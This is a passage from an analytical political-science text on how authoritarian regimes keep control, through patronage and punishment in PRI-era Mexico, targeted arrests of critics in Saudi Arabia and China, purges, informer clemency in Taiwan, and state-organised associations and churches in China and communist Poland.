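The PAN's lower figure might partly reflect less need, since the party was stronger in richer cities. That explanation is less convincing for the PRD, which did best in poorer, rural places. The PAN did the same as the PRI where it held the governorship, favouring its own municipalities and punishing the PRI's.

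Opposition mayors also complained of less visible penalties. They said PRI officials delayed money that the government had already allocated, particularly before elections, and funded fewer hospitals, roads and housing projects in opposition towns. A comparison of annual budgets could miss these delays, because a payment that arrives after the election still appears in the accounts.

### PRONASOL and the choice between loyal and undecided voters

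A party with money to hand out can spend it on undecided voters or on its own supporters. Some theories predict that it will favour the undecided, because loyal voters would support it anyway. Others predict that it will favour its supporters, because their loyalty depends on continued rewards.

The National Solidarity Programme (PRONASOL), an anti-poverty fund, can be used to study the choice between patronage and punishment. President Carlos Salinas's government ran it from 1989 to 1994 and spent an average of 1.18 percent of national income a year on it. *The Politics of Vote Buying* (Magaloni 2006) used the first database to cover the programme's payments to more than 2,400 municipalities over its whole life.

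The form of a benefit affects whom a party can reward with it. In *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief* (2016), Diaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni distinguish private benefits, such as scholarships, cheap credit and building materials, from public works. Officials can withdraw a scholarship from a family that switches to the opposition, but they can't easily take back a paved road or keep the PRI's opponents from using it.

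One account holds that parties like the PRI direct private benefits to their core voters because local bosses know these people well enough to judge how little they will accept and whether they will keep their side of the bargain. Public works are more useful where the party can't tell supporters from opponents, though they give it less control over each voter. In this account, spending on supporters isn't wasted, because it maintains their loyalty.

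To tell whether the PRI was mainly buying undecided voters or rewarding loyalists, we need to know what form its spending took and how poor each place was, as well as where the money went. We would expect private benefits to go to closely contested places in the first case and to PRI strongholds in the second. But a stronghold may be loyal because of earlier payments, and the PRI's core supporters were the rural poor, who also had the greatest need.

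Using 1997 budget figures, Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast found that the size of the winning margin had no effect on a municipality's funds. This counts against the idea that the PRI bought undecided places with bigger budgets, but it also means that safe towns received no extra money. The party may have favoured loyal voters mainly through the kind of benefit it gave them.

Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues find that spending at politicians' discretion won significantly more votes than benefits people received by right, but did less for the poor. An official told them that when the next administration tried to audit PRONASOL, many projects listed in the program's books were unfinished or did not exist.

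The government then gave up much of its discretion over who received benefits. From the late 1990s it distributed money for local public works by a poverty formula, and from 1997 it paid cash to poor mothers whose children attended school and clinics. In 2009 Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues interviewed recipients of the cash payments in 48 poor communities in Oaxaca. All of them said their benefits were safe however they voted. One mother recalled, "Before, you had to be with the PRI to get anything from the government." By 2009 the PRI had been out of the presidency for nine years, which may also have contributed to the recipients' confidence.

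### The threat of losing land

Governments can use budgets to reward as well as punish, so it is hard to tell whether hope or fear kept voters loyal. Land rights offer a better test of whether fear did. Many rural Mexicans had insecure rights to the plots they farmed in ejidos, communities that held land collectively. From 1993 the government gradually issued certificates that confirmed these existing rights and made them enforceable. The certificates gave people no new land, but they made it harder for local politicians to threaten to take away the land people already had.

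*Vote Suppression and Insecure Property Rights* (Castañeda Dower and Pfutze, 2015) compared the spread of land certificates with the results of about 10,000 municipal elections. Certification significantly increased votes for the main opposition parties. The effect disappeared in municipalities where the PRI had already lost an election, as we would expect if certification worked by removing the party's power over land.

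In a preliminary draft from 2012, the same researchers found that the opposition gained from higher turnout while the PRI's vote did not fall. This suggests that some opposition supporters had been staying home out of fear. The draft also explains that land is a poor reward because officials have to take a plot from one villager to give it to another, and they may lose as much support as they gain. If officials instead threaten to take land and the villagers comply, they don't have to take any.

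More secure land ownership might also change what people want from a government. *Are Land Reforms Granting Complete Property Rights Politically Risky?* examined the same programme across six federal elections and found a shift towards the pro-market party equal to 6.8 percent of that party's average vote share. It attributes the shift to people becoming more conservative when they have full property rights.

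Both effects could have occurred. But a change in economic views doesn't readily explain why the effect in municipal elections disappeared once the PRI had lost locally. The municipal results are therefore better evidence that the threat of loss had kept some voters from abandoning the PRI.

### Fraud and violence in reserve

The PRI also cheated, most famously in the 1988 presidential election. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former PRI politician, led a left-wing coalition against Salinas. On election night the authorities announced that the computer system had failed. The official result gave Salinas 50.7 percent and Cárdenas 32.5 percent. Magaloni considers the fraud certain but says nobody can establish whether Salinas would have lost without it. The party may have wanted to push its share above half because it needed a secure majority among the new members of Congress who would ratify the result.

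Fraud can't explain most of the PRI's victories. Before the economic crisis of 1982, the party usually won by wide margins that fraud increased only slightly. Cheating was easiest in the countryside, where there were few opposition observers, but the opposition often had no candidates there.

The ruling party, the PRI, let some local officials decide how to manipulate elections. *Configuring authority over electoral manipulation in electoral authoritarian regimes* (Benton 2017) examines a reform in one state that allowed certain municipalities to restrict political rights and make people vote in public. State leaders tended to give this power to officials in PRI strongholds, where they could inflate the vote with little risk of protest, and in places where support had recently fallen. They kept tighter control where the opposition was well established and more likely to expose clumsy fraud.

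Violence was usually the last resort. According to Greene (2007), in *Creating Competition*, the PRI tried to buy off opponents first and punished selected people if that failed. Officials could cut off their water and electricity, threaten their livelihoods, or have them jailed or beaten. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the government massacred student protesters and hunted down radical leftists. The full extent of torture and disappearances became known only after the PRI lost power, so older descriptions of the regime as mild understate how much people had to fear.

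Heavy repression hurt the PRI politically because the party wanted its opponents to run in elections. In 1976 neither the left nor the right took part. The following year the government reformed the electoral rules and eased repression, and much of the left gave up on revolution and returned to party politics.

### Why the opposition parties stayed apart

The PAN and the PRD both wanted democracy, but the PAN favoured free markets and the PRD a larger economic role for the state. The PRI stood between them and could win moderate voters from both. Greene argues that the PRI's advantages helped create this division by affecting who was willing to join an opposition party.

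In his model, a politician who wants office values joining a party at

*p*(*so* + *e*) − *c*,

where *p* is the party's chance of winning, *s* the chance of becoming its candidate, *o* the value of office, *e* the satisfaction of promoting its message and *c* the cost of joining. The satisfaction is greater the more the politician agrees with the party.

Suppose that office is worth 10. The chance of a nomination is 10 percent in the crowded PRI and 50 percent in the opposition, and joining the opposition lowers a person's payoff by 0.2. A moderate gets 4 in satisfaction from either party, while a radical gets 8 from the opposition and nothing from the PRI.

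| Politician | Opposition's chance of winning | Value of joining the PRI | Value of joining the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Radical | 10% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 50% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Radical | 50% | 0.5 | 6.3 |

When the opposition has little chance of winning, only radicals join it. An opposition party made up of radicals takes positions that most voters dislike, which keeps its chances low. It also struggles to ally with a party of radicals from the other side of the political spectrum. Arriola and colleagues showed how a president can divide opponents by offering them posts, but in Greene's model the PRI's advantages divide its opponents even if it offers them nothing.

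Greene tested this with 1,470 survey responses from party leaders and activists in 1999, comparing their economic views with conditions in the year they joined their party. Opposition politicians who wanted to run for office tended to hold more extreme views if they had joined when state-owned companies made up more of the economy and repression was worse. This fits the theory, but the survey included only people still active in 1999, and the full models explained just 10 to 12 percent of the variation in views.

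### How the system came apart

Several changes after 1982 made it easier to vote against the PRI. The voter in the earlier example would switch to the opposition after any of the last three changes below:

| Situation | Value of a PRI victory in the town | Value of an opposition victory in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 7 |
| A crisis leaves the PRI able to offer only 6 | 6 | 7 |
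| An opposition mayor raises local revenue worth 4 | 10 | 11 |
| The opposition has a 20% chance of taking national power and would then favour its own towns | 8.4 | 8.6 |

The debt crisis of the 1980s left the government with less money for rewards. It also pushed the government to open the economy to trade, and some towns began to earn more from the United States than they could expect from Mexico City. In Ciudad Juárez, on the border, local revenue rose by 300 percent in 1984, the first year of a PAN administration. The city had depended on the state for about 70 percent of its revenue, but within a few years it was raising more than 70 percent itself.

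Weingast reports that in 1995, opposition parties were more likely to govern municipalities in states that traded more with other countries and in states with more residents living in the United States. The analysis controlled for income, literacy and how rural a place was. Because it covers a single year, it can't show that trade came before the change of party.

The opposition's early victories gave it a local base and made a national victory easier to imagine. As the last row of the table shows, voters can switch sides without thinking victory is likely. The opposition won about 3 percent of municipal elections in the early 1980s, about 20 percent after 1995 and later 40 percent. Its share of single-member seats in Congress rose from around 8 percent in 1994 to nearly 50 percent in 1997, after a currency crisis and a deep recession.

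The PRI was also losing its control over elections. A 1996 reform made the Federal Electoral Institute, which ran national elections, independent of the government. Public funding gave opposition parties more money, and the PRI's share of campaign spending fell from 72 percent in 1994 to 38 percent in 2000. That year the PAN's candidate, Vicente Fox, won the presidency, and the PRI handed over power peacefully.

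Magaloni argues from the handover that fraud alone had not kept the PRI in office, since a party that relied on fraud should have tried it again. Independent election officials probably helped prevent this. The opposition also governed most large cities by then and could have mobilised more people against a stolen result than in 1988.

Greene gives less weight to the economic crisis and more to the sale of state companies, which had supplied the PRI with jobs, contracts and hidden campaign money. State companies' share of the economy peaked at 22.3 percent in 1983 and fell to 5.5 percent by 2000. He points out that the PRI stayed in power long after the 1982 crisis, and that in 1994, 43 percent of the voters with the worst opinion of its economic record still planned to vote for it. As the party's advantages shrank, moderates joined the opposition and made it more attractive to ordinary voters.

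The argument that Magaloni developed with Diaz-Cayeros and Weingast predicts that some unhappy voters will keep supporting the PRI. In their account, a crisis hurts the party mainly by leaving it with less to give or withhold. Their explanation and Greene's therefore both depend on the PRI's control of public money, but Greene's also gives a reason why the opposition could not exploit the crisis sooner.

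Greene's account explains the timing less well. State companies shrank gradually from the mid-1980s, while the opposition gained rapidly after 1994, a pattern better explained by a tipping process among voters. The size of state companies is also an imperfect measure of the party's resources, since the government created PRONASOL while it was selling those companies.

*Democratization and authoritarian party survival* examines how the PRI, after losing the presidency and the resources that came with it, avoided a fatal split and regained the office two terms later. This suggests that more than federal patronage held its politicians together, although the party still controlled many state and local governments, which had their own budgets.

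## Punishing prominent figures to deter the rest

Some regimes jail one well-known person to frighten many others, whereas Mexico's ruling party could punish a whole town by cutting its budget. If imprisoning a famous preacher deters the preacher's million followers, the government doesn't have to arrest them.

Political scientists describe three ways the arrest can reduce dissent. It may silence the preacher, who fears going back to prison (direct deterrence). It may frighten people who see it happen (indirect deterrence). It may also reach people who never hear of the arrest, because there are fewer attacks on the government for them to read and repeat (downstream effects). Backlash works against all three, since the arrest may anger people enough that they dissent more.

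### What deterrence requires

An arrest deters onlookers only if it raises the punishment they expect for speaking out by more than it raises their desire to speak out.

| Who is watching | Value of speaking out | Risk of prison | Net gain from speaking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower, before any arrest | 2 | 1% | 1 |
| The same follower, after a famous preacher's arrest | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| The same follower, after an ordinary user's arrest | 3 | 4% | −1 |
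| Another famous critic, before the preacher's arrest | 12 | 10% | 2 |
| The other critic, after the preacher's arrest | 13 | 10% | 3 |

When a regime arrests a famous preacher, a follower becomes angry but learns little about the risk to people who aren't famous. Other famous critics learn nothing new, because they already expected to be at risk. The arrest of an ordinary social media user frightens the follower more, because the follower could easily have been the one in prison.

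Deterrence also requires that people who keep quiet are safe. *A Theory of Demographically Targeted Repression* starts from the principle that punishment deters efficiently only if the threat depends on what each person does. People who expect to be punished anyway have less reason to keep quiet.

### Saudi critics on Twitter

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, measured these effects in one of the world's most repressive countries. Saudi Arabia bans political parties, trade unions and demonstrations, so many activists campaigned on Twitter, which an estimated 41 percent of the population used. Pan and Siegel found 49 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and January 2017 over their online activity, 36 of whom still had active accounts. The group included Sunni clerics, activists for the Shia minority and campaigners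 for women's right to drive.

The study drew on more than 300 million tweets from the prisoners, from people who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted them, and from other Saudis with large followings. In this last group, Pan and Siegel identified 14 figures who were similar to the prisoners but had stayed free. Arabic speakers rated the political content of tweets on a scale from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive).

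Prison did quieten the prisoners themselves. The 25 who had been released by the time of the study tweeted less in the month and year after their release than they had before their arrest. Their average rating on the regime rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release, then became negative again over the next year, though less so than before. Their calls for collective action, already rare, almost disappeared.

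The effect on the former prisoners' followers was small. Their replies to the former prisoners and retweets of them became less critical, largely because they repeated the former prisoners' milder words. But these replies and retweets made up less than 2 percent of what the followers posted.

In the rest of their tweets, followers became more critical of the regime, its policies and Saudi society. They also kept engaging with the former prisoners, whose average retweets per tweet rose from 13 in the year before arrest to 60 in the year after release. Google searches for the prisoners' names jumped after the arrests, then soon fell back. The 14 similar figures tweeted as much as before and were just as critical.

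The evidence that followers dissented more is weaker than the evidence that the prisoners dissented less. The increase in followers' criticism was not consistently statistically significant. Pan and Siegel also rated tweets only from followers who had interacted with a prisoner both before and after the arrest, which leaves out anyone the arrest scared away completely. Their count of all interactions avoids this problem and shows no decline. It is safer to conclude that the arrests failed to silence followers than that the arrests emboldened them.

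The comparison with similar figures also has a weakness, because some of them may have been out of the government's reach. One, the women's rights activist Hala al-Dosari, later held a post at Harvard, and another went into exile.

Pan and Siegel expect backlash mainly where repression is public, its targets are prominent and the government can't quickly censor the reaction. Tweeting is also much safer than protesting in the street. From 2017 the Saudi government turned to wider repression, including a purge of about 500 businesspeople, princes, ministers and activists late that year. It may have concluded that jailing a few critics was not enough, but the data end too early to show whether the harsher approach worked better.

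### Arrests that provoke protest and arrests that prevent it

Street protest is a harder test, because taking part is more dangerous. Schulte and Steinert (2023), in *Repression and backlash protests*, examined whether arrests of members of cultural identity groups around the world set off protests. Protests were significantly more likely after a leader's arrest, but mass arrests were not significantly associated with protests. Schulte and Steinert argue that a leader's arrest symbolises an attack on the whole group and gives its members a shared occasion to act. It may therefore help them coordinate.

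This method is good at detecting protests that an arrest caused but poor at detecting those it prevented. A leader's arrest could set off protests that week and still leave the movement unable to organise any a year later.

Demirel-Pegg and Rasler (2020) studied the 2013 Gezi Park campaign in Turkey using reports from a major newspaper, which they checked against two sets of Twitter data. The number of protests fell after police detained activists away from demonstrations, but rose after police used violence against crowds, whether with tear gas and water cannon or with deadlier means.

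The two studies may have reached different results because they cover different kinds of people. Schulte and Steinert found that a leader's symbolic value was linked to protest, while membership of an organisation did not explain their result. The Gezi activists mattered more for their work than for their symbolic value. Removing an organiser can leave a campaign without plans or money, especially if it has no strong organisation to supply a replacement, while angering few people outside it. Timing may also explain part of the Turkish result, since the police added targeted arrests to their tactics during a campaign that eventually faded, though Demirel-Pegg and Rasler do not claim that the arrests ended it.

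Deren Onursal and Adam Hobbs reach seemingly opposite conclusions in two papers on arresting protesters. *Protest and handcuffs* (Onursal and Hobbs, 2026) covers 149 countries from 1991 to 2020 and finds that arrests lengthen the time until the next protest. The delay is longest when protesters directly challenge the government's hold on power. In the conference paper *Handcuffs and Backlash*, they find that arrests at peaceful protests usually lead to more protest. Arrests reduce protest only where the authorities systematically torture detainees. The backlash also weakens as elections approach, when citizens will soon have another way to punish their leaders.

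Both results could be true, because an arrest might delay the next protest but lead to more frequent protests later. The difference could also come from the second paper's focus on peaceful events.

The finding on torture fits only part of the Saudi evidence. Torture of political prisoners was common in Saudi Arabia, and former prisoners became more cautious, but their Twitter followers did not, perhaps because one of several million users faces little risk of arrest, however terrible prison is. In the United States, where protesters have less to fear, *Protest arrests and future protest participation* (2011) found that many people arrested at the 2004 Republican convention became less willing to protest, though often only selectively.

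Backlash is also hard to explain after it has occurred. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) reviewed political science articles from 2000 to 2023 and modelled three possible causes. Repression may make people angry, make it easier for them to organise, or teach them something about the government. More than one cause can operate at once, and more protest doesn't necessarily show which did. The cause matters to a ruler because hiding an arrest might prevent anger but would do less against a movement that had become better organised.

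### Choosing the target and the moment

The most famous dissident is not always the best target. In a model from De Jaegher (2025), in *Whom to Repress*, a regime has a fixed budget for making dissent more costly and can divide it among dissidents as it likes. The best choice depends on how much the dissidents need one another:

| How much dissidents depend on one another | Best target for the regime |
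|---|---|
| Little, as with bloggers who write separately | The strongest, until they are no stronger than the rest |
| Moderately | The most able |
| Heavily, as in a plot that fails if one member drops out | The least motivated |

The bottom row helps explain why a regime might pressure someone the public has never heard of. A plot may collapse if its most hesitant member gives up, and that member is also the easiest to discourage.

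The timing of punishment also matters, because each protester's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. If the police can arrest 50 people, the risk is 50 percent in a crowd of 100 but only 0.5 percent in a crowd of 10,000. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a government that chooses when to act as activists join one by one. The government has reason to wait, but only while punishment can still deter people. If participants can't see how large the protest is, the government may wait longer to keep them uncertain, and the protest may then grow too large to deter.

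### Charges that damage a reputation

A government can try to limit public anger by prosecuting a critic for something unrelated to politics. Pan, Xu and Xu's *Disguised Repression* is named after this tactic, which uses charges such as tax evasion, bribery or soliciting prostitutes. The critic has often committed the offence, but so have many other people whom the authorities ignore. The public may recognise the political motive and still think less of the critic.

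In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how the charge against a jailed critic affects public opinion. Their 1,065 participants in China, mostly from cities, all read about an unnamed public figure who had criticised the government. Some then read that the critic had received three years in prison for spreading harmful information, and others that the sentence was for tax evasion or soliciting prostitutes. Both non-political charges lowered support for the critic more than the political charge did. They also increased approval of the arrest and made people less willing to express solidarity online.

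Even the political charge reduced support compared with no mention of punishment, so there was no backlash that the other charges could have prevented. This may be because respondents had no attachment to an unnamed critic. A real critic's followers might react differently.

Pan and colleagues therefore also studied 28 real critics whom China arrested around a crackdown in 2013. They used software to classify posts about them on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter:

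| Type of charge | Favourable posts before arrest | Favourable posts after | Hostile posts before | Hostile posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political (17 critics) | 42% | 58% | 21% | 19% |
| Non-political (11 critics) | 40% | 28% | 16% | 51% |

The charges may not have caused all of this large difference. The authorities chose who faced which charge, and critics with more followers were more likely to face non-political ones. News about a celebrity may also reach many people who never supported that person. The categories are debatable too, since two of the 11 non-political cases involved a charge of profiting from "spreading rumours", which comes close to punishing speech.

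The tactic requires courts that the government can influence but the public still trusts. In a 2018 survey, 85 percent of respondents in China considered the judicial system trustworthy. The tactic also takes time, because the government must find a plausible offence and follow normal procedure, so Pan and colleagues expect regimes to save it for influential critics. In a polarised country, the critic's supporters may not believe the charge.

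### Why hold a trial

In *Undue Process*, Shen-Bayh asks why rulers put opponents on trial when they could detain or kill them quietly. A trial gives a critic publicity, and the ruler usually knows the verdict in advance. Some scholars argue that courts conceal repression by making it look like ordinary justice, but Shen-Bayh doubts that this is a sufficient explanation. Stalin wanted the public to see his show trials, and opposition supporters today rarely believe political trials are fair.

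The case of Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny complicates the idea that ordinary criminal charges prevent backlash. Courts convicted him of fraud and embezzlement, which kept him from running for local office but did not end his campaign against President Vladimir Putin. While the authorities were prosecuting him again in early 2021, his team released a video about corruption that received more than 117 million views. Tens of thousands of people protested after a court sent him to prison that February. But he had recently survived a poisoning that investigators linked to the security service, so the protesters were not responding to the criminal charges alone.

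Other scholars think the main audience for a trial is the ruling elite. A ruler who follows a known procedure shows supporters which acts are punished and suggests that they are safe if they avoid those acts. This could explain why the Soviet leadership tried Stalin's former security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in December 1953, even though it convicted and executed him within a single day. The trial would not have convinced anyone that the courts were fair, but it may have suggested that the new leaders would not kill one another without some procedure.

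### Mercy for informers in Taiwan

A regime can also get more from each arrest by offering mercy to people who inform on others. When Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist Party retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war, it knew little about the communist underground there. In *Dissent Networks, State Repression, and Strategic Clemency for Defection*, Liu (2022) used newly declassified records of 7,266 people tried by military courts between 1949 and 1991, about one in seven of whom were sentenced to death.

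The courts were most likely to execute leaders, active recruiters and people close to them. Liu argues that the regime could not be sure it had caught everyone important, so it also killed those best placed to rebuild the network. The regime publicised executions in newspapers and on posters to frighten others.

People who turned themselves in were about a quarter as likely to receive a death sentence. Being close to a leader raised the risk for members who had not defected but lowered it for those who had, presumably because defectors close to a leader had more valuable information. People near a defector tended to be arrested sooner.

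A regime that offers informers leniency faces a commitment problem, because it could take their information and execute them anyway. The Taiwanese government wrote its offer into law, and judges weighed how useful and honest each informer had been. One defendant received a harsher sentence because he had not named people he had recruited.

The records come from a regime that tortured suspects, so some of the connections may be false. Liu used other sources to confirm 176 of the 214 leaders but could not check as thoroughly who had recruited whom. The tactic suited a secret hierarchy in which few people knew the leaders. Liu expects it to work less well against a leaderless protest, where informers have little to reveal that the police can't learn elsewhere.

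### Purging regime insiders

Frightening insiders is riskier than frightening the public, because ministers and generals who expect to be punished next may be able to remove the ruler. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared for his own life and overthrew Macías in 1979, then had him executed.

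*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) covers 572 members of the top ruling bodies in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 91 of them, including 32 percent of those who were members when the regime took power and 11 percent of those who joined later. Founding members are dangerous to rulers because they negotiated their positions from strength, appointed their own subordinates and know one another well. Roessler similarly finds that African rulers tend to exclude the allies who helped them take power.

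The two groups also met different fates:

| Fate after the purge | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| Prison | 23 | 8 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |

In *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, Goldring and Matthews argue that prison keeps a dangerous rival from plotting without convincing everyone else that they may be killed next. Angola's president left a purged minister, Nito Alves, free in the 1970s, and Alves attempted a coup. Saudi authorities arrested the former crown prince Mohammed bin Nayef in 2020 and charged him with treason. Goldring and Matthews suggest that executing him would have alarmed the rest of the royal family.

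The data show which punishments rulers chose more clearly than whether those punishments kept them safe. Rulers clearly preferred imprisoning founding members to executing them, but they were not significantly more likely to imprison them than to exile them. The 16 regimes were not a random sample, and 160 of the 572 people came from the Soviet Politburo, although the main results held when Goldring and Matthews left out each regime in turn.

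Wealthy businesspeople may have influence within a regime, but they rarely command troops, so a ruler can punish them with less fear of a coup. In September 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had long criticised the Communist Party, to 18 years in prison for corruption. Pan and colleagues note that China's high nominal tax rates make evasion common among private entrepreneurs, which leaves many of them open to prosecution. Other business owners can conclude from a case like Ren's that the state may overlook their offences only while they stay out of politics. Effective deterrence requires this link between behaviour and punishment. It is unclear from Ren's case alone how many business owners had been willing to speak out before he was sentenced.

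## State-organised associations and official religious bodies

A regime that jails a troublesome union leader still faces the union, whose members may choose someone equally troublesome. It can avoid this problem by controlling the union itself. Some regimes set up their own associations, known as GONGOs (government-organised "non-governmental" organisations). They may also make independent groups register and then supervise them, or recruit their leaders. These bodies organise people around work, charity, kinship or worship, while licensed parties accept similar limits to compete for office.

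Suppose a government permits only one teachers' union, pays most of its costs and approves its chair. Each of these powers helps the government in several ways:

| What the government gains | Licensing | Funding | Control of appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No room for a rival | A second union would be illegal | Only the official union can afford cheap loans for members | The chair keeps critics out of local branches |
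| Information | The union must file its membership list and minutes | Grant applications describe planned activities | The chair reports discontented teachers |
| A civic voice | Only the official union can speak for teachers at hearings | Grants pay for a newspaper and trips abroad | The chair picks the speakers |
| Leaders who depend on the state | Losing the licence would end their jobs | Grants pay their salaries | Loyal chairs move on to the education ministry |

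Even if teachers decide that the union is a sham, the government can still benefit because they have no legal alternative. But it will find it harder to use the union as proof that teachers are content.

### Registration in Jordan

Jordan regulated associations under a 1966 law until a new one replaced it in 2008. According to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), the old law let the government interfere extensively in associations' internal affairs. Jordan now has about 5,100 registered societies, but ICNL reports that vague rules still give officials wide discretion and that restrictions on registration and foreign funding remain a serious obstacle.

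A large number of associations is therefore a poor sign of freedom. A Brookings paper found that the number of Jordanian NGOs had doubled since 1989 while restrictions on them grew, and called the large civic sector a façade. The regime weakened the NGOs, but so did poor planning and unqualified staff at many of them.

Groups can avoid this supervision by not registering. Wiktorowicz's *The Management of Islamic Activism* compares Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood, which worked largely through legal associations, with the Salafis, a strict religious movement that relied on informal networks. He argues that the state's methods of control shaped how each movement organised. Officials can close a registered charity or replace its board, but an informal study circle has no licence for them to revoke. However, such a circle can't easily run a clinic or raise money in public.

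### Chinese organisations at the United Nations

For its 2025 investigation *China Targets*, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined 106 organisations from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan that hold consultative status at the UN. This status lets them attend and speak at Human Rights Council meetings in Geneva. ICIJ classified 59 of them as government-organised non-governmental organisations (GONGOs).

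Every Chinese NGO must register with the state and accept monitoring by a government department or the Communist Party, so ICIJ did not treat these requirements alone as sufficient evidence of close ties to the state. It counted an organisation only if it met at least one of three criteria: it received most of its funding from the Chinese state, had a current government or party official in a leading post, or made pro-China statements at the UN. Only 28 organisations met two or more.

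The criterion about statements is the weakest, because an independent group may sincerely agree with its government. But officials helped lead 46 of the 59, so at most 13 could have qualified through their statements alone. On their websites or in official documents, 53 organisations pledged loyalty to the party, and 12 let it intervene in decisions such as the choice of leaders.

The International Service for Human Rights, which trains activists to work with the UN and campaigns on this issue, gives a higher count of nearly a hundred accredited Chinese government-organised NGOs.

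These organisations have become much more visible at the Human Rights Council. ICIJ found three Chinese NGOs on the Council's lists of speakers in 2018 and 33 in 2024, and none of their statements criticised China. They also take up scarce speaking slots. At one 2024 session on China's rights record, Chinese GONGOs filled five of the ten slots for NGOs. China can also keep out competing NGOs because it sits on the committee that reviews applications for consultative status. According to ISHR, China has helped to stall at least 15 applications for eight years or more.

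Activists also described being watched. In March 2024, four people who said they were from a Chinese human rights association turned up uninvited at an office near the UN, minutes before a secret meeting between activists and the UN's human rights chief. Other activists reported that people with NGO passes had photographed them inside the UN building. This information is useful to a government that can put pressure on activists' relatives at home.

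Repression is probably a bigger reason than GONGOs that independent Chinese activists have become rare in Geneva. In 2013 the authorities detained Cao Shunli as she was leaving for a training course there, and she died in custody the following year. Her death discouraged others from travelling, and GONGOs now fill many of the places that repression left empty.

The organisations seem to persuade few of the people who deal with them. A former US ambassador to the council said they were masquerading as NGOs. In 2022, 20 of them joined an open letter urging the UN not to publish its findings on Xinjiang, but the UN human rights office published the findings anyway. The council then narrowly voted against debating the report, after President Xi Jinping had telephoned several heads of state. That vote probably owed more to ordinary diplomacy than to the NGOs. The organisations can still occupy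 speaking slots even if nobody believes them.

### Official and unregistered churches in China

China requires religious groups to register and accept state control. The official Protestant organisation is the Three-Self Patriotic Movement, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2025) describes repeated pressure on churches to join it. The official Catholic organisation is the Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association, founded in 1957. Many Catholics loyal to the pope have worshipped outside it, and the Vatican and the government disputed the appointment of bishops for decades before reaching a provisional agreement in 2018.

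An official church gives believers a legal place to worship, which should reduce the demand for illegal ones. It also gives the state influence over sermons, since clergy who displease officials may lose their posts. In China, rules introduced in September 2025 require religious personnel to support the Communist Party's leadership in their online activity, according to Amnesty International's *China*.

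Zion Church shows that independent congregations can survive alongside the official body. Ezra Jin Mingri founded it in Beijing in 2007. The authorities closed it in 2018 and barred him from leaving the country, but it kept growing until thousands of people across China attended its services. On 10 and 11 October 2025, police arrested Jin and nearly 30 other pastors, preachers and members in seven cities. The charge against him was illegal use of information networks, which carries up to three years in prison.

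The state freed Pastor Ezra Jin of Zion Church around 4 July 2026, after talks between Xi and President Trump, according to AsiaNews' *Zion Church, Pechino libera il pastore Ezra Jin come gesto per Trump*. That month prosecutors charged eight other church members, the advocacy group ChinaAid reported in *8 Beijing Zion Church Christians face trial as prosecutors sidestep defense attorneys* (2026). ChinaAid said the eight were still in detention in September.

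The authorities have mostly arrested Zion's organisers and left ordinary worshippers free. They have also used non-political charges of the kind Pan and colleagues studied. In 2025, courts convicted more than a dozen people linked to the Golden Lampstand, another unregistered church, of fraud, and sentenced one of its leaders to 15 years in prison. It isn't yet clear whether the arrests will push Zion's members into official churches, into smaller private gatherings or out of organised worship.

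### Poland's "patriot priests"

Poland's communist government could not replace the Catholic Church, because nearly the whole population belonged to it after the Second World War, so it tried to divide the clergy. In September 1949 the government created an organisation for sympathetic clergy, who became known as patriot priests. Wrona's *The Activities of the So-Called Patriot Priests and Catholics Collaborating with Communists* describes how the party and the political police funded and supervised such groups, and how the police used terror and compromising material to recruit members.

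The police looked for priests who were already in conflict with their bishops, and for survivors of Nazi camps, who they hoped would be grateful to the communists. The patriot priests said they agreed with the bishops on faith but represented the Polish people in politics. One of their journals advised clergy to mention the government's six-year plan and the fight against the Colorado beetle in their sermons. The pope excommunicated two of their leaders and an entire editorial board.

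Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2019), in *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration*, studied the effects three decades later. They estimated the share of patriot priests in each of Poland's 49 districts and combined these estimates with seven opinion surveys from 1985 to 1989. They scored respondents from 0 (full support for the opposition) to 1 (full support for the regime), and tested whether going to church made people less anti-communist in districts that had had more patriot priests.

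Regular churchgoers were generally more opposed to the regime than people who never went, but this difference was about a third of a standard deviation smaller in heavily infiltrated districts, or roughly 0.08 on the scale. Infiltration had no clear effect on how often people attended or how much they trusted the church. The published version, *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), also concludes that infiltration weakened the church's influence on the politics of frequent churchgoers.

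Because attendance and trust stayed steady, Nalepa and Pop-Eleches infer that most parishioners did not know which priests were working for the regime. But the patriot priests had a public organisation and journals, so some parishioners must have known. Catholics may also have kept going to Mass because their faith required it, whatever they thought of the priest.

Infiltration is also hard to separate from the upheaval that made it possible. Patriot priests were most common in the lands Poland gained from Germany in 1945, where settlers had replaced most of the population and many parishes were new. Priests there hardly knew their congregations and might have avoided politics even without infiltrators. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches found that the effect was concentrated among people born before 1950, who were old enough to have attended church during the campaign. This supports their explanation,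 but the same generation also lived through the resettlement.

The campaign failed nationally, and the church later helped bring down communism. The government had scaled the campaign back after 1956, when bishops regained more control over appointments. Some patriot priests then submitted to their bishops, while others refused to move to new parishes even under threat of excommunication.

### Village leaders who work for the state

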